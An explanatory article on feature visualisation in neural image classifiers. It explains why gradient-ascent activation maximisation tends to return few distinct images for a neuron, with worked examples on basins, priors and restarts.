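# Why gradient ascent finds few distinct images for a neuron, and how to find more

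## What feature visualisation does and what a single image leaves out

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. A computer searches for an image that makes that part respond strongly, and a person then looks at the image. Researchers use it mostly on networks that classify pictures. Such a network passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons (or units). For any given picture, a neuron outputs one number, called its activation. In the last layer of a classifier, every neuron stands for a class, such as "bell pepper". In the earlier layers, training rather than a designer determines what each neuron detects, so researchers have to find this out by experiment.

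Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at particular positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) opens its survey of the field with that experiment. Researchers studying an artificial network have a large advantage over Hubel and Wiesel because they have access to every connection. Instead of trying images one after another, they can calculate how any small change to an image would change the activation.

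### Activation maximisation, step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives the image x. The search is for

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

that is, for the image with the highest activation among all images of a given norm. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a constant. Without some such limit the problem may have no answer. A first-layer neuron, before any nonlinearity, adds up the pixels with a fixed set of weights, so multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies that sum by ten, and the activation can grow without end. With the norm fixed, the best image for such a neuron is its own set of weights, drawn as a picture.

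Deeper neurons have no such ready answer, and the search proceeds by gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random values. Erhan and colleagues used images of 28 × 28 pixels for a network trained on handwritten digits, and drew each pixel independently between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation. Then work backwards through the layers to get, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose a little. These rates together are the gradient. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
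3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction of the gradient: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to the norm ρ, which in the 2009 experiments was the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more. Some later work simply fixes the number of rounds: Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, always take 1,000 steps.

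A neuron with two input pixels shows how the loop works. Suppose its activation is a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the image must have norm 1. The loop starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is about 4.04. Further rounds approach (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5, the maximum for an image of norm 1. For a neuron deep in a network, the gradient differs from image to image, and the loop may stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation, although a very different image might have a higher one.

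To interpret a published image, a reader also needs to know exactly what a(x) was. A convolutional network repeats the same detector at every position in the picture, and the copies together form a channel. Most images in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which much later work follows, maximise a whole channel. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) instead maximises a single neuron at one position, because an image that excites the detector everywhere at once cannot show whether one neuron is sensitive to position. For class neurons, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the value before it is converted into a probability, since the probability of one class also rises when an image merely suppresses the others.

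### Why the search needs an image prior

The norm limit was enough for small images, and Erhan and colleagues got patterns that looked interpretable from the third layer of their digit networks. Larger photographs need more than a norm limit. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an example in which the search maximises the "bell pepper" neuron of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, without any constraints. The resulting image activates the neuron strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise.

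Part of the reason is that a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels has over 150,000 adjustable values, and very few settings of them look like a photograph. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, point to the locally linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large activation. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), layers that skip or pool pixels also leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the ascent copies into the image. The article states that nobody fully understood this effect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still describe the same problem in both older convolutional networks and vision transformers.

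The remedy is an image prior, a penalty or model that favours images resembling natural ones. In its simplest form the search becomes

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets how much that counts. Other priors alter the image between steps or restrict which images the search can reach at all. The common ones are these:

- L2 decay shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating.
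- Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.
- Gaussian blur, at every step or every few steps, wipes out fine detail directly.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes build up.
- A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves and takes the gradient steps on the waves instead of the pixels.
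- Magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, dates from 2023; it fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and leaves only the positions of the waves free.
- A learned prior is a model of real images, often a generator network, and the search looks only among images that this model can produce or considers likely.

Papers from 2025 still use the older priors. *SALVE* combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations, *Probing the Probes* relies on random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO.

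These methods all have drawbacks. Blur and total variation suppress genuine edges along with the noise. A strong learned prior gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the prior. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a penalised search returns a mixture of what the neuron responds to and what the penalty favours.

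### The grocery-store neuron

Even when the prior works and the image is readable, a single image can leave out some of what a neuron responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) examined the CaffeNet neuron for the class "grocery store". The photographs in that class include rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. Starting gradient ascent from averages of similar photographs produced eight recognisably different images for this neuron. Someone who had only the image of stacked fruit would describe a fruit detector and would not predict any response to a shop front. A search that ignores these differences can also mix colours, scales and parts of objects from several kinds of scene into one picture that resembles none of them.

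CaffeNet classified two of the fruit images as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. So an image can be a fair example of what activates one neuron and still activate another neuron more.

A single image misleads more easily in a hidden layer, where neurons have no class names to check it against. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron for which ordinary gradient ascent produces two eyes under downward-curving edges, apparently the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all had fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

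### Facets, invariances and unrelated concepts

Different images can activate one neuron for different reasons, and a person judging a set has to keep the reasons apart.

A facet is one of several visibly different kinds of input that strongly activate the same neuron. For example, produce, cashier and shop front are facets of the grocery store concept. In CaffeNet, Nguyen and his co-authors found no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects.

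An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the activation nearly unchanged. Cadena and colleagues illustrate this with two types of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a small patch of stripes only if they have a certain angle and spacing and fall in the right place. A complex cell responds to the same angle and spacing wherever the stripes fall. In the standard model, a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two striped filters shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the stripes have phase φ, the sum is proportional to cos²φ + sin²φ, which is 1 for every φ. Activation maximisation may give one patch of stripes for each cell. The two patches look alike, so they don't show that only the complex cell is invariant to the position of the stripes. Cadena and colleagues therefore hold that the set of strongly activating images is more informative about a neuron than the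 single best image.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual example is a neuron in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images synthesised for it contain distinct cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reject the idea that it responds to some subtle visual quality that cats and cars share. The definition has not changed much since. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses "multiple unrelated concepts", while *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses the more careful "seemingly unrelated".

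We can measure an invariance by applying a change to the image and watching the neuron's activation, but whether two kinds of image belong to one concept is a judgement that people may make differently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found a CaffeNet neuron whose synthesised image looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The neuron might detect "something underwater", with animals and divers as its facets, or it might be a true amalgam of separate concepts. Their procedure may also have failed to separate the kinds of image cleanly. They tried two other methods on such neurons and could not settle the question.

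Much recent work avoids polysemantic neurons by visualising the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each direction is a feature, and its weight for a given image is a single number, so gradient ascent can maximise it just as it maximises a neuron's activation.

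Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of that network. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two features that each responded to one orientation and a leftover feature that responded to both. The leftover feature weakened as she raised the sparsity penalty. Gorton acknowledges that her examples are selected. Even when this separation succeeds, it removes only the mixing of unrelated concepts. A single concept can still have many appearances, and a set of images for a feature has to show them, just as a set for a neuron does. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature in an image-generating network for which synthesis produced human figures from different random starts, at two of the three stages of generation where the feature was most active. The matching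 dataset images also showed human figures, in various artistic styles.

### A set of images, and why the top photographs are not enough

The task is therefore to produce a set of images that each activate the neuron strongly and together represent the range of inputs that do so. Coverage is the share of the kinds of strongly activating input that the set represents. Whoever makes the set has to choose and state a numerical threshold for strong activation.

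Zhou and colleagues formulate the task as finding a probability distribution q over images whose average activation reaches a chosen level and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. If p is spread smoothly over images, a q with all its probability on one image is infinitely far from p, so a single image is the worst possible answer by this measure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

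One shortcut is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and show those that activate the neuron most, often the top nine. Real photographs need no prior and are always readable. They can also come from the whole range of activations, while gradient ascent usually produces images from only one extreme.

The top nine photographs, however, can be as narrow as a single synthesised image. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues studied a CaffeNet-like network and found a channel whose top nine images were all human faces, although it also responded to the faces of cats and lions. Another channel responded to both dog faces and flowers, but its top nine images included no flowers, while the optimised images partly showed them. Looking at more photographs helps, but the result then depends on the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues argue that when strong activations are rare, most images that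 pass a threshold are just above it, so a slightly different threshold can change many of the selected images and what the neuron seems to detect. As a precaution, Gorton divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and draws photographs at random from each.

Photographs also don't show which part of the image a neuron responds to. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Gradient ascent from noise gives better evidence, since whatever appears in the image either raised the activation or was favoured by the prior. It also doesn't depend on a dataset that happens to contain the right picture. However, the images it produces can be hard to interpret, even with newer networks. Zhou and colleagues, who were testing a rival method of their own, showed raters sets of four MACO images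 for each of 100 sparse autoencoder features in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Human raters scored the clarity of the shared concept at 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Olah and colleagues synthesise images to establish what causes the neuron to fire, and use dataset images to test how it behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it. Neither method will find an input that is missing from the dataset and that gradient ascent never reaches from its starting points.

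## Why gradient ascent ends at the same image

Gradient ascent gives only one image per start, whatever the neuron. Whether different starts give nearly the same image depends on basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of all starts from which gradient ascent ends at the same local maximum. Restarts give similar images only when a few basins cover most of the region from which the researcher draws the starts. This depends on the neuron, the image prior and the sampling method, so restarts can work well for one neuron and fail for another.

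### One start gives one image

The update x ← x + η ∂a/∂x is deterministic because the gradient depends only on the current image, so the same starting image, step size and number of steps lead to the same result. At a local maximum the gradient is zero and the image stops changing, even if many quite different images would activate the neuron just as strongly.

Most published images come from a procedure that includes random transformations of the image between steps. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on different ways of describing an image to an optimiser, therefore calls feature visualisation stochastic. Repeated runs with the same objective put the eyes, for instance, in different places. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, doesn't always remove this variation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis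 that tests activation maximisation on ImageNet classifiers, reports six runs for each of eight classes, all from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed seed. The six images for each class were similar but not identical. Rounding is a plausible cause, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This can change the last digits of the sum, and the difference can grow over many steps.

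The thesis treats this variation as useful because the repeated runs show slightly different versions of what the neuron has learned. But repeating runs is a weak way to look for facets, because runs that differ only by rounding stay in the same basin unless they start near its edge.

### Many starts and the size of basins

Suppose the researcher draws starts from a distribution with density π(x), and let Bₖ be the basin of the k-th local maximum. The probability that a run ends at that maximum is

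Pₖ = ∫ π(x) dx, taken over Bₖ,

which is simply the share of starts that fall in the basin. The height of the maximum does not appear in this formula. A mediocre maximum with a wide basin turns up more often than an excellent one with a narrow basin, and if only one start in a million leads to a facet, no realistic number of restarts will show it.

The result also depends on the coordinates in which the computer takes its steps. According to *Feature Visualization*, rescaling the gradient leaves the optima where they are but stretches and shrinks their basins. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives the example of choosing two numbers, x and y, that each minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)². Each can end at 1 or −1, which gives four solutions, and from random starts x and y are as likely to end with opposite signs as with the same sign. If we instead write x = u + s and y = v + s, where s is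 shared, and take the gradient steps on u, v and s, then x and y become more likely to end with the same sign.

For example, from a start at x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, ordinary gradient descent initially changes y at a rate of −0.40, so y goes to −1 while x goes to 1. With the shared part, the gradient for x also moves y, which initially changes at a rate of +0.71, crosses zero and reaches 1, as x does. Both versions have the same four solutions but reach different ones from this start. Likewise, two people who visualise one neuron from the same noise image may get different results if one adjusts pixels and the other adjusts waves.

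Runs can also end at different local maxima and still show the same kind of thing. When the objective is a whole channel, moving a pattern a few pixels hardly changes the activation, so a great many local maxima can differ only in layout. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give an example from a network that predicts brain-scan responses. They maximised its predicted activation for seven regions of the visual cortex, with five random starts per region. The images for each region varied in geometry but showed the same category. All five images for the motion-sensitive region contained streaks, and those for a face-sensitive region contained facial features.

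This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the face images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. All the runs also used greyscale images built from the same coarse 64 × 64 grid of waves, with the same penalty, so the restarts for a region shared much more than their target.

One image can also contain several facets, so the number of distinct images is a poor measure of the number of facets. When *Human-aligned Deep Learning* enlarged the image to 768 × 768 pixels and ran 10,000 steps, a single picture for the "lemon" neuron showed lemons from far away and close up, whole and sliced.

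### The complex cell

The complex cell from the visual cortex shows how much depends on the exact shape of the activation function. The standard model of this cell, the energy model, has two striped filters with outputs p and q, and its activation is p² + q². Assume the filters are equally strong and at right angles to each other as vectors. A gradient step then adds 2ηp to p and 2ηq to q. Both grow by the same factor, so their ratio, which determines the phase of the stripes, stays the same. Rescaling the image to a fixed norm gradually shrinks everything else in the image.

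A noise image that contains a faint trace of stripes at phase 70° therefore ends as a clear patch of stripes at 70°. Each run is deterministic, but noise has no preferred phase, so random starts recover every phase.

A real cell is unlikely to be so exact. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells, each with its own best phase. If the weights and phases are slightly uneven, some phases of the stripes produce slightly more activation than others. Cadena and colleagues built such a cell, in which every phase gives over 80% of the maximum activation but a single phase is best. They argue that activation maximisation will find this phase and miss the others. In their trial of six images without any pressure towards variety, four ended at the best patch and two did not, so a single best phase doesn't guarantee that every run reaches it.

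A simpler unit isolates the effect. Take only the images on a ring, where φ is the phase of the stripes, and let the activation be

a(φ) = 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ.

The maximum activation is 1, at φ = 0°, and the minimum is 0.8, at φ = 180°. The slope is −0.1 sin φ, so gradient ascent decreases φ towards 0° from any phase between 0° and 180°, and increases it towards 360°, which is the same image, from any phase between 180° and 360°. This one basin covers the whole ring except exactly 180°, where the slope is zero and a random start practically never lands. A thousand restarts, all run to the end, therefore produce the same image, even though the unit's activation is at least 80% of its maximum everywhere on the ring.

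Making the unit more nearly invariant does not help. With a(φ) = 0.999 + 0.001 cos φ, the activation at the worst phase is 99.8% of the maximum, yet every start still ends at 0°, though it takes a hundred times longer. The finished runs show which phase is best but not how close the others come. Runs end at the full range of phases only if the activation is exactly the same at every phase.

Some evidence suggests that near-ties are common in trained networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) moved images as far as possible in pixel distance from a neuron's most activating image while keeping the activation high. Across 77 neurons, with ten random seeds each, most of the resulting images activated the neuron as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images do. This standard differs from 80% of the maximum, because a synthetic maximum can be far above anything a photograph produces. A large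 pixel distance can also come from a change that a person would barely notice. Still, the result is consistent with many distant images activating a neuron nearly as strongly as the best one, though a finished run of gradient ascent never shows them.

### Variety from unfinished runs

Gradient ascent runs can also produce different images because they have not yet converged. The table shows runs from three starting points on the ring, calculated with a step size of 0.1 and φ in radians. Runs that start on the other side of the ring follow mirrored paths.

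| Start | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (activation 0.99) | 11° (1.00) | 4° (1.00) | 0° (1.00) |
| 90° (activation 0.90) | 40° (0.98) | 15° (1.00) | 1° (1.00) |
| 150° (activation 0.81) | 108° (0.87) | 54° (0.96) | 3° (1.00) |

After 100 steps, these three starts and their mirror images give six patches of stripes with clearly different phases, all with at least 87% of the maximum activation. Stopping there would give a set that looks diverse, but that diversity is gone after 500 steps.

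This unit does respond to every phase, as the early set suggests, but the spread of images in that set is not evidence of this. A selective unit with a(φ) = 0.1 + 0.1 cos φ, whose activation drops to zero at 180°, has the same slope, −0.1 sin φ, so its images after 100 steps have exactly the same phases. The activations distinguish the two units, since the selective unit reaches only about 35% of its maximum at 108°.

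Automatic stopping rules can cause the same confusion. Suppose a run ends as soon as one step raises the activation by less than 0.0001. On the ring, the rise per step is about 0.001 sin²φ, which is below that limit within 18° of either the best or the worst phase. About one random start in ten therefore stops at once near the worst phase, where the ring is nearly flat. The simplest protection is to let the runs continue and check whether the images still change.

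### Activation maximisation as a search for a mode

A probability distribution gives a more general description of what happens on the ring. Give every image x the density

p(x) = exp((a(x) − λR(x)) / T) / Z.

This is a Gibbs distribution, where λR(x) is the weighted penalty from the image prior, T is a positive number called the temperature, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. (If R is instead defined to be high for natural images, λR(x) is added rather than subtracted.) The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring images.

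The mode of a distribution is the point where its density is highest. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = (a(x) − λR(x)) / T − log Z.

Subtracting the constant log Z or dividing by a positive T doesn't change which image has the highest value, so the image that maximises the penalised activation is the mode of the Gibbs distribution at every temperature. Zhou and colleagues prove this for T = 1 and regard activation maximisation with a penalty as a search for the mode.

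Lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution on the highest-scoring images. If two images score 1.0 and 0.8, the density of the better one is exp(0.2/T) times that of the other, which is 1.2 times at T = 1, about 7 times at T = 0.1 and nearly 500 million times at T = 0.01. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a finite collection of images, those tied for the highest score share all the probability equally as T approaches zero. In the perfect complex cell, all phases tie, so all remain equally likely. In the ring unit, only φ = 0° remains, although sampling at a higher temperature would return the other phases as well.

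Gradient ascent differs from the zero-temperature limit because it stops at whichever local maximum its starting point leads to, while the zero-temperature distribution contains only the global maximisers. If several basins are large, restarts can therefore find images outside that distribution, including some with mediocre scores.

Two other papers explain this similarly, in terms of sampling. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) starts from Langevin sampling, which is gradient ascent on the logarithm of a density with noise added at each step. Without the noise, the procedure finds modes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier forms of activation maximisation as samplers with the noise set to zero, and attributes the loss of diversity to the missing noise. Srinivas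 and Fleuret count random shifts of the image as a structured kind of noise, which makes the usual procedure a biased sampler. This may explain why repeated runs vary more in layout than in content. Random shifts can move an eye across the picture, but they are unlikely to turn a pile of fruit into a shop front.

Srinivas and Fleuret also raise a problem specific to class neurons. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class values, so adding the same function g(x) to every class value leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each class value and can move the maxima. Two classifiers that assign identical probabilities to every image may therefore have different maxima for "grocery store", and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that images found by gradient ascent may be of limited use for interpreting a classifier. This objection is weaker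 if the aim is to describe the neuron's own output, because that output includes g.

### Why a mode can be atypical

In a space with many dimensions, the most probable image can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. The sequences people see have about 600 heads, because there are vastly more of them, even though each one is less probable.

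The same happens with images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value independently follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every value is 0. If 0 stands for mid-grey, this mode is a plain grey image.

A typical sample looks nothing like the mode, which is at the origin. Its squared distance from the origin is the sum of 150,528 squares, each equal to 1 on average, so its distance is about √150,528 ≈ 388, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The density at the origin is e^75,264 times the density at a typical sample, but the volume at distance r grows as r^150,527, which outweighs the difference in density. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound of e^(−9d/64) on the probability that a sample in d dimensions lies less than half the typical distance from the mode. Here the bound is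 e^(−21,168).

A slightly inaccurate optimiser does not solve the problem either, because nearly all its results still lie close to the mode, outside the region that contains nearly all the samples. To reach that region, its errors would have to be about as large as a sample's typical distance from the mode, and it would then behave more like a sampler than an optimiser.

The Gaussian example shows that a mode can be unrepresentative, so a high score alone doesn't make an optimised image typical of what activates a neuron. It is less certain how far this applies to natural images, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and the distribution of photographs is not Gaussian and may have many modes, some of which could look ordinary. The mode also depends on the coordinates used to describe the images. Changing the coordinates can move the point of highest density,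 although the samples stay the same.

A mode can also be atypical without leaving out a facet. Samples from the standard Gaussian all look like television static to a person. The grey mode lacks their grain, but there are no separate kinds of image for it to miss. Experiments are needed to tell whether a mode leaves out something that matters to the neuron.

Some experiments suggest that real optimised images are unusual. Bladon and Bent's best image for the face region produced about four times the predicted activation of the only portrait photograph they compared it with. Nguyen and colleagues examined the neuron for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, using an earlier method that does gradient ascent on the input code of an image generator. From different random starts, the method kept producing a close-up of one plant on a green background. These pictures resembled the nine photographs that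 activated the neuron most, while randomly chosen photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

### When the prior makes the images alike

The objective that gradient ascent maximises includes the penalty, so the penalty can make the resulting images alike even when the neuron responds strongly to different ones. For example, an "image" could be a single number z, with activation a(z) = 1 − (z² − 1)². The activation has two equal maxima, at z = 1 and z = −1, which stand for two facets, and it falls to 0 halfway between them.

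Subtracting the L2 penalty λz², which favours small values, moves the maxima of the score inwards to z = ±√(1 − λ/2). At λ = 1 they are at about ±0.71, where the activation is 0.75. At λ = 2 they meet at z = 0, and for any stronger penalty every start ends there, at an image that does not activate the neuron at all. This case is extreme, but it can be detected because the activation drops as the two facets merge.

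A prior that favours one of the facets is harder to detect. If the penalty is instead λ(z − 1)², the prior favours images near z = 1. At λ = 0.4 both maxima still exist, but the border between their basins has moved from 0 to about −0.28, so more starts lead to the favoured facet. Above λ = 0.5 the other maximum disappears and all starts end at z = 1. The activation there is still 1, the highest possible value, so checking it would not show that a facet is missing. Rerunning the same starts with a weaker or different prior would recover the missing facet.

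This risk is greater with learned priors, since a generator may produce some kinds of image easily and others hardly at all. Bladon and Bent did not use a generator, so the facial features in their images cannot have come from one. For the region that responds to places, they got only patterns of straight lines and declined to call them scenes.

The cardoon images show how hard it can be to tell whether the method or the neuron makes them so similar. The method applied L2 decay to the generator's input code. This amounts to a Gaussian prior with a single peak, which might well draw different starts together. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a learned prior and added a small amount of noise, but the images still lacked diversity. They suspected that the learned prior was a poor model of the codes. However, the cardoon images closely match the neuron's nine top photographs, which suggests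 that the neuron was at least partly the cause.

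## Running random restarts and reading the result

Restarting gradient ascent from many random images is the simplest way to look for a neuron's other maxima. The fraction of runs that end at each maximum estimates Pₖ, the share of starts in its basin. The findings depend on where the runs start, when they stop, which results count as strong, and which count as the same. Publications often don't state some of these choices.

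### The procedure

1. Choose a distribution of starting images, draw n images from it independently and record the random seeds.
2. Run gradient ascent from each start, with identical settings, until the images stop changing.
3. Measure the activation of every finished image without the penalty and without random transformations. Discard the images below a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Group the remaining images by a stated distance with a stated cut-off.
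5. Show one image from each group, with the number of runs that ended there and the range of their activations. Also state how many runs fell below the threshold.

Researchers often start from independent pixel noise, but these images hardly differ at the scale of a whole object. If every pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, the average brightness of a 50 × 50 pixel patch has a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so all the starts look like nearly the same even grey at that scale. Noise in the Fourier waves, which Zhu and Cangelosi use, can vary more at large scales if the low-frequency waves are strong enough. Photographs vary even more, and they can steer the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of large ostrich heads against a blue sky, the search changed the birds but ended at the same type of picture. A statement such as "80% of runs ended at this image" therefore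 means little unless the reader knows how the researcher chose the starting images.

A cut-off relative to the best run can be too strict. For the face region that Bladon and Bent studied, the best image reached an activation of 0.34 and the portrait photograph reached 0.08. A run that ended at 0.17 would fail a cut-off of 80% of the best run, despite having about twice the photograph's activation. A researcher can instead divide each run's activation by the highest activation among real images, as *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) does with more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The highest activation in a random sample of photographs rose roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so a report should also state how many photographs the researcher used.

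The survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions stopping a run either at a desired activation or after a fixed number of steps. Runs stopped at a desired activation generally haven't reached local maxima, so grouping their images doesn't count basins. A fixed number of steps is acceptable if the researcher checks that it is enough, for example by saving the images after N steps, continuing to 2N and grouping both sets. If there are fewer groups at 2N, the runs had not converged at N. Random shifts make convergence harder to judge because the image keeps moving slightly. For a related task, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, switched the shifts off at the end and took 50 more steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

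Pixel distance between two images is easy to compute but sensitive to small shifts. Distance between the activations they produce in some layer of a network is closer to how people judge similarity, but a late layer of the network under study may have discarded the difference between two facets. Features from a separate network avoid that problem, although synthetic images may be unlike anything in that network's training data.

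The cut-off needs calibration, for example by running the same start several times with different random shifts and measuring how far apart the results are. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* found visible variation among runs from one noise image, so a difference of that size between two restarts is not evidence of a second basin. Some neurons have no separate groups. Restarts on the perfect complex cell end at a continuous range of phases, so the number of groups depends entirely on the cut-off. For such a neuron, the range is more informative than the number of groups.

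### What nine starts found in 2009

Later writers who claim that restarts give similar images often cite the experiment with which Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation. They tested two kinds of network with three hidden layers. These were deep belief nets, which learn a probability model of their inputs one layer at a time, and stacked denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore a deliberately corrupted input. They trained these networks on two datasets, one of 2.5 million distorted MNIST handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and one of 100,000 greyscale patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels).

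For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues ran gradient ascent from nine images of uniform noise, rescaling each image to the fixed norm after every step. Most starts gave "roughly the same prominent input pattern", and the final activations were close to one another, though their report doesn't give the values. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the image and could have many local maxima. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the activation of these units had close to a single peak.

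They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that most patterns were specific to their own unit. This check matters because restarts would also agree perfectly if the procedure drew the same picture for every unit.

With larger natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the optimisation no longer converged to a single maximum. Erhan and colleagues suggested that digits and 12 × 12 patches had worked because they are relatively simple distributions, and they doubted that units would have one simple representation as images grew. The variety of what the images contain seems a more likely reason than the number of pixels, which can't explain the change alone because the digit images have 784 pixels and the larger patches only 400. An ImageNet photograph contains far more variety than a digit or a patch.

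The nine random starts also pointed in fairly similar directions in pixel space. For two images of uniform noise between 0 and 1, the average product of corresponding pixels is 1/4 and the average square of a pixel is 1/3, so their cosine similarity is about 0.75, an angle of about 41°. Noise centred on zero would give starts about 90° apart. The starts are similar because they share the same average grey. This would make no difference to a unit that ignores overall brightness, but for other units it may have contributed to the agreement.

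### How later summaries changed the result

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, write that Erhan's group found very few unique samples "even with relatively distributed initialization". They use this to motivate a sampling method and do not mention the 20 × 20 patches. A reader might also think "distributed" means that the starts were different kinds of image, but all of them were independent noise. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues similarly write that different random starts often converge to similar results, but they do not name the datasets.

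Other summaries suggest the opposite. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the results of activation maximisation depend heavily on the initial image. Cadena and colleagues, who compare restarts with a diversity term, list multiple random starts among the ways to show a neuron's facets. All of these statements can be true of some neurons and some starts, but none supports a general rule. The 2009 experiment alone found both outcomes.

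### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mahendran and Vedaldi produced the clearest early result for convolutional networks, using AlexNet and two VGG networks, all trained on ImageNet. For each of a few neurons, they ran activation maximisation from four random images, with 300 steps per run. Their image prior combined a limit on pixel intensities with total variation and random shifts.

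The four images for a neuron differed in geometry and style. For one neuron, they looked like four variants of a vehicle wheel. They varied more than the 2009 digits did, but all four showed the same kind of object. Mahendran and Vedaldi interpret such differences as invariances of the neuron. They don't report a distance between the images, or the four activations, which would show whether all four wheels activated the neuron equally strongly.

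They did run this kind of check for inversion, a different task in which the search reconstructs an image from a layer's activations. For each of 24 photographs, they ran 24 random starts and compared the final errors. If the errors are nearly equal, the differences between the reconstructions reflect what the layer ignores, but if the errors vary, some runs may have got stuck. The standard deviation was about 0.02 or less, except at the setting that gave the image prior the most influence. Their activation maximisation used that same numerical setting, though with a different objective, so the reassuring result does not carry over to the wheels. Printing the final activation under every image would be an easy way to do the equivalent check for activation maximisation.

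Bladon and Bent did so in 2026 for their restarts on brain regions. Their gradients passed through V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer with 40 layers, so the agreement within each region is indirect evidence about transformers. But they maximized a region's average predicted response, taken over 38 to 523 points on the cortex, minus the average elsewhere. A single neuron inside the transformer might behave differently, since averaging can hide the preferences of individual points.

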